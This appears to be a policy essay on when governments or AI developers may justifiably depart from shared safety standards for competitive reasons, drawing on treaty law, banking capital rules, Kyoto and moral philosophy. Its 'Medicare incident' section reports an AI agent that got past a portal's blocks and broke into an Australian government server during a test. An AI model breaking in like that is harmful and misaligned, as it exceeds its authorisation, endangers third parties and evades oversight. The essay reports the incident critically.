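The best-known judgment on these excuses concerns a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped most of its work in 1989, after protests over the environmental damage, and declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. The International Court of Justice ruled on the dispute, by then between Hungary and Slovakia, in 1997.

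Hungary argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally, partly because the project had become less profitable than the two governments had expected. The Court replied that any fall in profits was too small to transform the parties' obligations radically. It also rejected Hungary's arguments about the end of communism and advances in environmental knowledge. The two governments could have dealt with the new knowledge under the treaty's own provisions.

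The Court rejected Hungary's argument of necessity. It accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but found the dangers too uncertain or too distant to count as a grave and imminent peril. It also found that Hungary had other ways to deal with them and had helped to bring the situation about.

Hungary's third argument was that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty by building a replacement scheme on its own territory. The Court found that the breach occurred only when Czechoslovakia diverted the river in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. It also found the diversion disproportionate to Hungary's own breach, because Czechoslovakia had taken 80–90% of the water in that stretch of the river. The Court held that the treaty remained in force even though both sides had broken it.

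The ruling on profits bears most directly on competitiveness. If a rival skips safety tests, a developer that must run them may earn less, but it still has to run the same tests as before. Article 62 would apply, if at all, only to a much more drastic change.

Even economic collapse may not be enough to establish a plea of necessity. Argentina defaulted on its debts in 2001, and its economy shrank by about a tenth the following year. When foreign investors sued over its emergency measures, arbitration tribunals disagreed about whether to excuse Argentina. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected the plea of necessity. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the tribunal excused Argentina for about 17 months, relying mainly on an emergency clause in its investment treaty with the United States. An AI industry falling a few months behind its rivals is a far less serious emergency than Argentina's.

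None of these rules covers political declarations such as the Paris Declaration, because the governments that sign them don't intend to create legal obligations. International law therefore does not restrict departure from most of today's AI safety standards, which is a reason to ask whether a departure is justified as well as whether it is lawful.

### Why agreements include escape clauses

An escape clause lets a government depart from an agreement temporarily or partially under stated conditions. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained why governments want one in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government that signs a trade agreement doesn't know how much pressure its own industries will put on it later. It may refuse to sign, or leave during the first crisis, unless a clause lets it give way for a while and then comply again. Using the clause has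 to carry a penalty, because governments would otherwise use it all the time.

Suppose membership of an agreement is worth 6 to a government over the coming years, and ignoring the rules would gain it 1 in a normal year and 8 in a crisis. Without an escape clause, the government complies in normal years and leaves in a crisis, for a net gain of 2. If it can use an escape clause by giving up 3 each time, it still complies in normal years, but in a crisis it uses the clause and stays in the agreement, for a net gain of 5. If it had to give up only 0.5, it would use the clause every year. If it had to give up more than 6, it would leave in a crisis, just as it would without a clause.

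World Trade Organization (WTO) rules contain a clause of this kind, called a safeguard. A government may temporarily restrict imports if a surge in them causes or threatens serious injury to a domestic industry. It must first investigate and publish its findings. The restriction can last four years, or eight with an extension, and the government must relax it gradually if it lasts more than a year. Countries whose exports are affected can ask for compensation. If they don't get it, they can raise their own trade barriers by an equivalent amount, although in some cases they must wait three years.

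In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. WTO judges ruled that the United States had not met the conditions for safeguards, and the EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003. The safeguard clause had not prevented a doubtful use, but the threat of EU tariffs was enough to end it, and the United States stayed in the WTO.

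An AI safety standard would need a different penalty for suspension than trade agreements use. When a government suspends a trade commitment on steel, foreign exporters know what they have lost, and their governments can retaliate. If a government suspends a safety test, much of the harm is a higher risk of an attack or accident, and the people at risk may be in countries that trade too little with it to retaliate effectively.

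### The EU's escape clause for banks' trading risk

The EU's treatment of a Basel banking standard, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, is the fullest example of a jurisdiction using an escape clause because others hadn't kept up. The standard requires banks to hold capital against falls in the value of the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade. The Basel Committee developed it after the 2008 financial crisis showed that banks had held too little, and completed it in January 2019. The Committee's members agreed to apply it from January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

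Basel standards have no legal force, so a member that adopts them late breaks no treaty. When the EU wrote this standard into law in 2024, it added an escape clause, Article 461a of the Capital Requirements Regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that the Commission must monitor how other countries implement the standard. If they deviate significantly, it can postpone the EU rules by up to two years or amend them for up to three. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

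The AI Act has no comparable clause, which is why the EU needed a new law, the Digital Omnibus, to postpone its high-risk duties.

#### Two postponements

The Commission first used Article 461a in July 2024, to move the EU's start date for the standard from January 2025 to January 2026. Canada and Japan had already applied the standard, but the United States had not and had not said clearly when or how it would. In June 2025 the Commission moved the date again, to January 2027, which used up the two years.

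The European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025) attributed the second postponement of the market risk rules to further delays in other major jurisdictions. The financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, called hesitation elsewhere worrying but promised that "the EU shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom". She said in the same statement that EU banks had to remain competitive.

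Other governments were waiting too. In January 2025 Britain's bank regulator delayed its version of the new Basel rules by a year, to 2027, to learn more about American plans. The following month Canada's regulator, which had moved early on trading risk, suspended planned increases in a related minimum requirement, partly because other countries were behind. Each government had a reasonable explanation, but each delay gave the others another reason to wait, and the delays alone were enough to deprive the standard of much of its effect.

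By March 2026 the United States had published a new proposal, but it departed from the Basel standard and gave no start date. Britain planned to apply the standard formulas from 2027 and the rules on banks' own models from 2028. The Commission cited both countries but was especially concerned about the United States.

#### The multiplier

The Commission could not postpone the rules again, so it used its power to amend them. The act it adopted on 4 June 2026 lets the rules start on 1 January 2027 but softens them until 31 December 2029. For example, it cuts the main part of the requirement under the standard formula by 10%. It also lets banks use their own risk models even if those models fail a test that compares their results with those of the bank's pricing models.

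The most important change is an optional multiplier for banks whose requirement would rise under the new rules, even after the other concessions. The bank divides its requirement under the old rules by its requirement under the new ones, and multiplies the new requirement by the result:

multiplier = old requirement ÷ new requirement

This always brings the bank back to the old requirement, and the bank recalculates the multiplier every three months. Two imaginary banks show the effect, in millions of euros:

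| | Old requirement | New requirement | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank A** | 1,000 | 1,300 | 0.77 | 1,000 |
| **Bank B** | 1,000 | 800 | Not available | 800 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 2,100 | | 1,800 |

The new rules would have raised the two banks' combined requirement by 5%. Under the act it falls by 10%, because Bank A avoids its increase and Bank B keeps its reduction. *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (August 2026) quotes the Commission as describing its aim as "capital neutrality", which is accurate for Bank A. If a bank can use the multiplier, the new rules can lower its requirement for trading risk but can't raise it, leaving other capital rules aside. Banks that calculate their whole requirement with a simplified formula can't use the multiplier, so their requirements may still rise.

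It is fair to describe this as adopting the rules while suspending much of their effect. AFME (2026), an association of banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, reads the act similarly and welcomed a multiplier that "effectively offsets" increases in capital requirements. A bank that uses the multiplier won't need any extra capital for trading risk under the new rules before 2030, seven years after the date Basel members had agreed.

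The adoption still changes what banks must do. They must build the systems to calculate the new requirement, and those that use the multiplier must disclose this and publish their requirement under the old rules as well. This lets supervisors and investors see how much capital the multiplier removes, which a plain postponement would not have shown them. A bank may stop using the multiplier but can't start again. The EU had applied all the other parts of the Basel package since January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*.

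#### Did the Commission prove its case?

The Commission clearly showed that major rivals were behind on the trading-risk standard. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2026) reports that the standard was in effect in just over 40% of member jurisdictions at the end of September 2026, compared with about 85% for the new credit-risk rules. But most of the remaining members had announced that their banks must apply the full package by April 2027, so this part of the Commission's case may soon weaken.

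There is less evidence that the gap would hurt EU banks. The Commission reasoned that banks can easily sell trading services across borders. This is plausible, since a pension fund in Paris can buy a derivative from a bank in New York. But the act's explanation contains no estimate of how much business EU banks would lose. The Commission therefore documented the second of the competitiveness argument's six premises but largely assumed the third.

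The Commission also used the clause to fix problems that had little to do with foreign rivals. For example, the act lowers the capital banks need for trading permits in the EU's carbon market. The Commission justified this mainly by citing new research on how permit prices move together. It added that discussions with foreign regulators suggested they might do something similar.

The length of the relief is harder to defend. The European Commission said that other major jurisdictions were expected to be at least a year late, but it chose three years, the maximum that Article 461a allows, on the grounds that banks need stability. Although the relief was a response to other countries' delays, nothing in the act ends it early if the United States and Britain catch up in 2028.

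Measured against Rosendorff and Milner's theory, Article 461a has firm time limits, but the EU gives up almost nothing by using it. The limits had some effect, because they required the Commission to bring the rules into force. However, the Commission could use its powers to postpone and to amend one after the other, so the full rules can be five years late. The EU pays no compensation to Canada or Japan, whose banks took on the burden first. The Commission itself also decides whether other countries have deviated significantly, though Parliament and the Council can overrule it.

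#### After June 2026

Parliament and the Council had three months to object to the act, extendable by three more, so the period would have ended by early December at the latest. Neither appears to have objected. In *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, published in October, Bautzer (2026) described the relief as granted and added that it had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. Perhaps banks don't want to pay for models under rules that may change again in 2030.

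The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, has eased another part of the standard, the boundary between assets that a bank trades and assets that it intends to keep. A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations to support implementation* (2026) reports that the authority issued a no-action letter on this boundary in August, advising national supervisors not to prioritise enforcing it. The EU has therefore departed from a single standard in three ways, by postponing it, weakening it and relaxing its enforcement.

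The temporary changes may lead to permanent ones. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission would start work later in the year on new rules to ensure a level playing field with the United States. *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the European Banking Authority was close to making recommendations by late November. The final reforms may not keep every concession. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported on 3 December that the Commission would probably drop a rebate for banks that use the standard formula.

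The Basel Committee expects to publish its review of the EU's new risk-based capital rules in the second quarter of 2029, while the multiplier is still in force. As in 2014, a poor grade would carry no penalty.

### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada had a similar complaint about the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, and left it. It had promised to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 at 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2011 its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal. He argued that the treaty could not work because it did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China, and said that complying would cost about C$14 billion.

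Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol was lawful. Article 27 let any party leave on a year's notice, without giving a reason, once it had been a member for three years. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the period Canada's target covered. Canada therefore avoided the final check on its emissions and the penalty for missing the target, which was a stricter limit in the next period.

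Kent's argument about rivals was a weak justification. The United States had rejected the Protocol in 2001, and the text never gave China a binding limit. Canada knew both facts when it ratified in December 2002, so the gap between it and its rivals was not the unexpected change that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention would have required. Canada's own position had changed more, because its emissions had risen and the deadline was close.

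The EU also missed an agreed date, but it kept the Basel standard in its law, set an end date for the relief and made banks report what the new rules would require. Canada's emissions target ended when it left the Kyoto Protocol. A government that wants its partners to believe it will return should follow the EU's approach, although the EU's plans for permanent changes show that even a promise to return by a set date can weaken. An unconditional exit clause with a notice period does little to stop a member from leaving just before it would be held accountable for its record.

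### Leaving the Council of Europe's AI Convention

The exit clause in the Council of Europe's AI Convention is easier to use than Kyoto's. Under Article 35, a party can leave at any time by notifying the organisation's Secretary General, without giving a reason or completing a minimum period of membership. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a notice that arrives on 10 March takes effect on 1 July. Canada had to wait a year to leave the Kyoto Protocol, and a member of WAICO would have to wait at least as long.

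Three to four months is short notice in diplomacy, where other governments may need longer to agree on a response. It is also close to some developers' lead over their competitors. A government could release its developers from a safety duty before a rival had trained its next model. The risk is small for this treaty because it contains no specific tests for frontier models, but a stricter AI treaty with the same clause would be fragile.

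The Convention has no escape clause for members whose rivals remain outside, and a member would rarely need one. Article 3 doesn't require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. A government worried about strategic competition therefore has little reason to leave. If it is worried about the burden on private companies, it can change its declaration about how it will deal with them. These provisions make the Convention easy to join and remain in, but they also make continued membership a poor indication of how strictly a government controls its developers.

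### Anthropic's conditional promise

AI companies have written similar conditions into their safety policies. These policies are examples of promises that depend on what competitors do, though they are not agreements between jurisdictions.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to stop developing or deploying a model if tests showed it might cross certain risk thresholds. Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company may now keep working on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one. The promise to pause now applies only if Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

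The company said that government policy had shifted "toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that federal action on safety had been slow. It said it would keep to industry-leading safety standards, but that following its earlier approach too rigidly could leave it behind its rivals. City AM suggested the change could be the start of a slippery slope.

A reasonable argument for the new condition is that one company's pause prevents less harm once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, and may give influence to a developer that takes less care. But a second dangerous model can still add to the harm, for example if it is cheaper or if thieves copy it. The company also judges its own lead, and has a financial interest in concluding that the lead is small.

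The condition causes a more serious problem if every company adopts it. Suppose two careful developers are level, and each has a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. Neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if both would prefer to. They would do better if each promised to pause as long as the other did. Both could then pause safely, provided that each could check on the other. Article 461a resembles this second promise because it responds to what other jurisdictions do, not to whether European banks are ahead.

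OpenAI had already included a more demanding condition in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and assess whether the change would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public announcement is a small burden, but it would let outsiders see when the company used the exception.

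Both companies wrote their own conditions and can rewrite them without anyone else's consent. The EU's clause is harder to change because the Commission must act within limits set by law and two other institutions can stop it.

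## When is a departure on competitiveness grounds justified?

A government can lawfully ignore most of today's shared AI safety standards, because they are non-binding political declarations. Whether ignoring a standard is right depends partly on whom it protects. A government's duty to fellow members can weaken when they stop cooperating, but its duty to people abroad whom a model might hurt is harder to escape, because those people haven't broken any promise.

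### Duties when others don't cooperate

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for waiting for others to comply first in *Leviathan* (1651). Where no power can enforce an agreement, whoever keeps it first has no assurance that the other side will do the same. Hobbes wrote that a man who keeps every promise when nobody else does makes himself "a prey to others". Governments are in roughly this position, since no world authority can compel the United States or China to test a model.

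Hobbes also limited this excuse to fears that arise from something that happened after the agreement, because a danger that didn't stop someone from promising shouldn't stop them from performing. By that test, Canada could not cite the American absence from the Kyoto Protocol, because it knew about that absence when it ratified. He also held that once one side has performed, the other must too, and that everyone must seek peace as long as they have some hope of getting it. A government should therefore at least try to obtain assurance from its rivals before it gives up on them.

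H.L.A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people restrict their freedom for a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play, and applied it to schemes that are just and whose benefits people have accepted. Governments that test their models could therefore complain about a member that enjoys the added safety but skips the tests, and they would owe that member much less restraint in return. Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a group can't obligate people by giving them benefits they never asked for. If he is right, a government that never joined the standard has little duty of fair play to follow it.

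The legal philosopher Liam Murphy (1993) argues in *The demands of beneficence* that other people's failures do not increase what one owes, at least for beneficence, the duty to promote other people's good. Suppose ten governments each owe $1 billion to a pandemic fund, and four refuse to pay. On this view, the other six still owe $1 billion each, although the fund would do more good if they also covered the missing $4 billion. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) objects that utilitarianism, which requires whatever does the most good, makes unfair demands on those who comply when others don't.

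Even the word "unfair" is disputed. According to Horton, in *Fairness and fair shares*, Murphy denies that such demands are unfair in the standard sense. A rule requiring everyone to make up for others' failures treats everyone alike. The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) raises the more basic objection that people in desperate need shouldn't suffer for others' failures either, and that their suffering is much worse than the donors'.

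Murphy's argument gives a departing government only limited help, because it keeps a member's share from growing but doesn't reduce it. A government that owed six weeks of testing still owes six weeks. But keeping a standard alone can cost more. In the earlier two-jurisdiction game, a strict rule costs $2 billion a year, and business worth another $3 billion leaves if the other jurisdiction is lax. If Murphy's argument extends from aid to safety, the strict government could ask for relief from the extra $3 billion, but not from the original $2 billion.

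That extension is doubtful, because testing a dangerous model is more like taking care not to injure people than like giving to charity. Rawls counted the duty not to harm others among the natural duties, which people owe each other whatever they have agreed. A restaurant that loses customers to a rival with no refrigerators still can't serve spoiled meat. Similarly, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets members respond to a breach by suspending a treaty, but not the protections for people in humanitarian treaties. An army must treat its prisoners decently even if the enemy mistreats its own. An AI safety standard probably wouldn't qualify as a humanitarian treaty, but the reason for the exception still applies, because the people at risk did not commit the breach.

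The duty not to endanger people isn't absolute. Nearly every useful technology puts someone at risk, and how much care is reasonable depends partly on its cost, which a rival with laxer rules can raise by drawing business away. But most of the business one country loses this way is gained by another, so a government shouldn't treat a billion dollars of lost business as equal to a billion dollars of damage to foreigners.

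### "If we don't, others will"

A government may reply that its restraint protects nobody, because another country will build the same model anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper (Glover, 2003, in Polish). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. A hired killer could make the same excuse, but Glover thought it was hard for anyone who judges acts by their consequences to refute.

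Glover's most promising answer is that refusing has side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead, and can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. An act can also start what Glover calls a spiral, as when each person who sells a falling currency lowers confidence in it and gives others a reason to sell. The delays to the banking rules on trading risk may have spread in this way. Glover adds that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a very large effect, while most people attract little notice. Likewise, a departure by the United States would influence other governments far more than one by a small state.

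Glover also argued that harms too small to notice still count. He imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal a bowl of 100 beans from one of 100 villagers. A week later they return, and each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now harms any villager noticeably, but the villagers go just as hungry. Similarly, if twenty governments each weaken a safety rule slightly, and together they make a serious attack more likely, each is responsible for part of the increase.

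Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, revisited the problem that consequentialism seems unable to condemn an act that makes no difference by itself, even when many such acts together do great harm. Considering the probability that a single act will trigger the harm helps with many of these cases. If one more departure has a 2% chance of causing a standard to collapse, the departing government should count 2% of the resulting harm against leaving.

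Part of Glover's paper supports the competitiveness argument. He rejects the question "What if everyone did that?" when it ignores how others will behave, because a state that disarmed alone on that basis might be destroyed. He also admits that side effects won't always defeat the excuse. A government could therefore use the excuse successfully, but it would have to show that its rival would build an equally dangerous model just as soon, and that a second such model would add little danger. The last point is especially hard to show, since every developer that skips its tests can have its own accident.

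### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation of its capabilities. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

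The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal repeatedly blocked its requests, but the agent found a way to make the server follow instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

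The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) reports that the portal was an old system for aggregate statistics, separate from the systems that process claims and payments, and that the authorities have since switched it off. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor.

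Even so, Australians bore the risk of a system a foreign company was still testing. They had no say in its safeguards, and their government didn't hear about the break-in for 84 days. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but waited until 10 September to report it, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese's complaint that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all".

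National rules could have improved the warning. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. Australia plans to introduce one in 2027, along with an AI safety regulator. Its government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

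These laws may give foreign developers a reason to take more care, but Australian officials would still find it hard to supervise a test inside an American company before anything went wrong. The American government is much better placed to supervise such tests. A shared standard could commit it to doing so for the benefit of people abroad, if the standard covered internal testing as well as released products.

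The incident isn't evidence that competition or American deregulation caused the break-in. President Biden's order on sharing test results, since revoked, probably wouldn't have stopped an agent in the middle of a test. Australia also had its own weaknesses. Its systems didn't detect the intrusion, its staff took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A human hacker might have found the same hole, so better security in Australia would have protected Australians whatever rules America had.

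It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but also reports that the federal police hadn't investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### A test for departures

These arguments support a test with six parts. A government may depart from a shared safety standard on competitiveness grounds if it:

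1. measures a loss that the standard causes;
2. verifies that important rivals don't adhere to the standard;
3. shows that no milder remedy would work, such as a subsidy, a market access condition or renegotiation;
4. limits the departure and keeps the protections that people abroad rely on;
5. sets an end date;
6. gives notice and accepts review.

Measuring the loss matters because it determines how much relief is justified, and because the people who would bear the added risk deserve more than a guess. Proponents of the strategic argument would object that a country can't wait for proof if it could never regain a lost lead. That is a reasonable concern, so a forecast should be enough if the government publishes its figures and assumptions. The EU's banking clause doesn't require even a forecast of this kind.

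The condition about rivals follows from Hobbes and from fair play, since both excuse a party only when others don't cooperate. It also guards against mistakes like David Sacks's assumption that Chinese developers carried no comparable burden. He and President Trump might answer that China will never allow proper verification, and nobody can yet reliably detect a secret training run. A government could meet this part with evidence about a rival's published laws and enforcement, and with intelligence estimates of what the rival hides. Anyone who shares Rawls's view of natural duties will object that a rival's conduct doesn't affect what a government owes to people abroad. The fourth part answers that objection.

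If the loss is financial, a government can subsidize testing, which moves the cost from developers to the taxpayers whom the tests protect and takes nothing from people abroad. It can also put pressure on the rival by setting conditions on market access, or work with other members to renegotiate a badly designed rule. All of these remedies have critics. Subsidies can start a subsidy race, and a small market can't impose conditions on a large one. The Global Times objected to another mild remedy, the chip export controls that Dario Amodei supports. A government needn't try every remedy before it departs from the standard, but it should explain with evidence why none would be enough.

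The fourth part is probably the most controversial. It would let a government exempt small firms from paperwork, for example, but not drop tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, or stop warning other countries about incidents. Pete Hegseth, who puts speed before alignment, would presumably reject it. Abiri would object from the other side, because he denies that dropping oversight makes a country safer. A government close to military defeat might still claim an exception. It would need to show that weaker safeguards would prevent the defeat, which is difficult when an unsafe model could also attack its own side.

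A departure needs an end date because competitiveness no longer justifies it once rivals apply the standard. Companies prefer a fixed period, so a government could end the departure on a set date or a year after its main rivals apply the standard, whichever comes first.

Notice gives other members time to prepare and a rival the chance to correct a false accusation. Outside review keeps the departing government from being the only judge of its own justification. Governments often resist such review, as they did in the 1987 missile treaty and the EU's banking clause. In a real emergency, a government could give notice on the day it leaves, and the review could follow a few months later.

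### Three departures under the test

| | EU relief on trading-book rules | EU delay of high-risk AI duties | US refusal of common frontier standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured loss** | Assumed | Savings estimated, but no loss to rivals | Not shown |
| **Rivals' non-adherence** | Documented | Not the reason given | Partly true, though China has rules of its own |
| **Milder remedy** | Shorter relief | Starting the duties as standards became ready | Joining on condition that China does |
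| **Protection of outsiders** | Old capital requirement remains for banks that use the multiplier | Frontier duties remain | Mostly voluntary commitments by companies |
| **End date** | 31 December 2029 | December 2027 and August 2028 | None |
| **Notice and review** | Consultation, then scrutiny by Parliament and the Council | Normal legislation, but no impact assessment | None |

The best defence of the EU's banking relief is that the EU acted fairly. According to the European Commission, the standard rested on the premise that all jurisdictions would apply it, in substance and on time, so that banks could compete on equal terms. The EU stated in its own law what it would do if others didn't. It then monitored other jurisdictions, held a two-month public consultation on its plans and consulted an expert group twice.

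Canada and Japan have the best objection. Hobbes excused the party that would have to go first, but they had already applied the standard before the EU. Some of the relief also responds to foreign deviations that the Commission had not yet observed but considered "extremely likely". A delay was justifiable while nobody knew what the United States would do, but three years of relief is harder to justify without an estimate of the loss. The Commission could publish an estimate in its 2026 report on the competitiveness of EU banks, where it planned to reassess its next steps.

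The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties fails the test as a competitiveness measure, because the legislators didn't try to show that rivals were taking business from European companies. Its best defence is that neither the technical standards nor the authorities were ready. No member state broke away from the others, either. The people who lose protection, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program, are mainly in Europe, and many of them can vote against the politicians responsible.

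However, the governments were partly to blame for the missing authorities, which weakens their claim to relief. The Commission's original proposal, which tied the start to readiness, fitted the problem better than fixed dates do. Lack of readiness justified some delay, but not a lasting exemption for more of the systems already on the market.

The United States' obvious defence for its refusals is that it broke no promise. It can also make Hobbes's argument more forcefully than anyone else, since nothing could compel China to keep a common rule. Abiri quotes Vice-President Vance's warning in Paris that authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. If a Chinese lead would endanger other democracies too, American restraint might not help the foreigners it was supposed to protect.

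The best objection is that people abroad never agreed to bear the risk either, as the Medicare incident illustrates. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026 themselves, which suggests that it would also have cost American companies little. Hobbes told people to seek peace while they had hope of it, but the American government refused to sign the declaration and also asked the G20 not to write new regulatory systems for AI. Its planned hotline with China for AI incidents is a step toward cooperation.

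Refusing to sign the Declaration therefore fails the test, mainly because nobody has shown that signing would cause a loss. A strict, binding standard would be a closer case. An American government could justify staying out of one if it offered to join when China did, made its developers report dangerous incidents to the countries affected, and reviewed the decision every year.

### Countries with and without frontier developers

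All six parts make sense for any country, but the evidence required should grow with the danger to people elsewhere. If the United States abandons tests for dangerous models, people in every connected country face more risk. If a country with no frontier developer does the same, very little changes abroad, at least at first. Such a country also has a weaker case for departing, because it has no frontier developers for the rule to drive away. It may hope to attract some, but failing to attract them is a smaller loss than losing an existing industry.

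Countries with leading developers could complain that this penalises success and that they face the fiercest competition. They do have more to lose, which the test takes into account. But they usually also have more alternatives to departing, such as money for subsidies, a large market that rivals want to enter, and sometimes control over chips.

The heavier burden should depend on where developers train and test models, not where they are headquartered. Otherwise a small state could offer cheap electricity and lax rules, host a dangerous project, and still claim the leniency meant for countries without an AI industry. Poor countries may need more time to train inspectors, as the FATF has recognised in its work on money laundering. That is a good reason to give them a later deadline, but it doesn't justify hosting frontier development without supervision.

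Countries without frontier developers should also help review other governments' departures, because their people bear some of the risk. Australia, for instance, could ask how quickly a departing government would make its developers report a break-in abroad.
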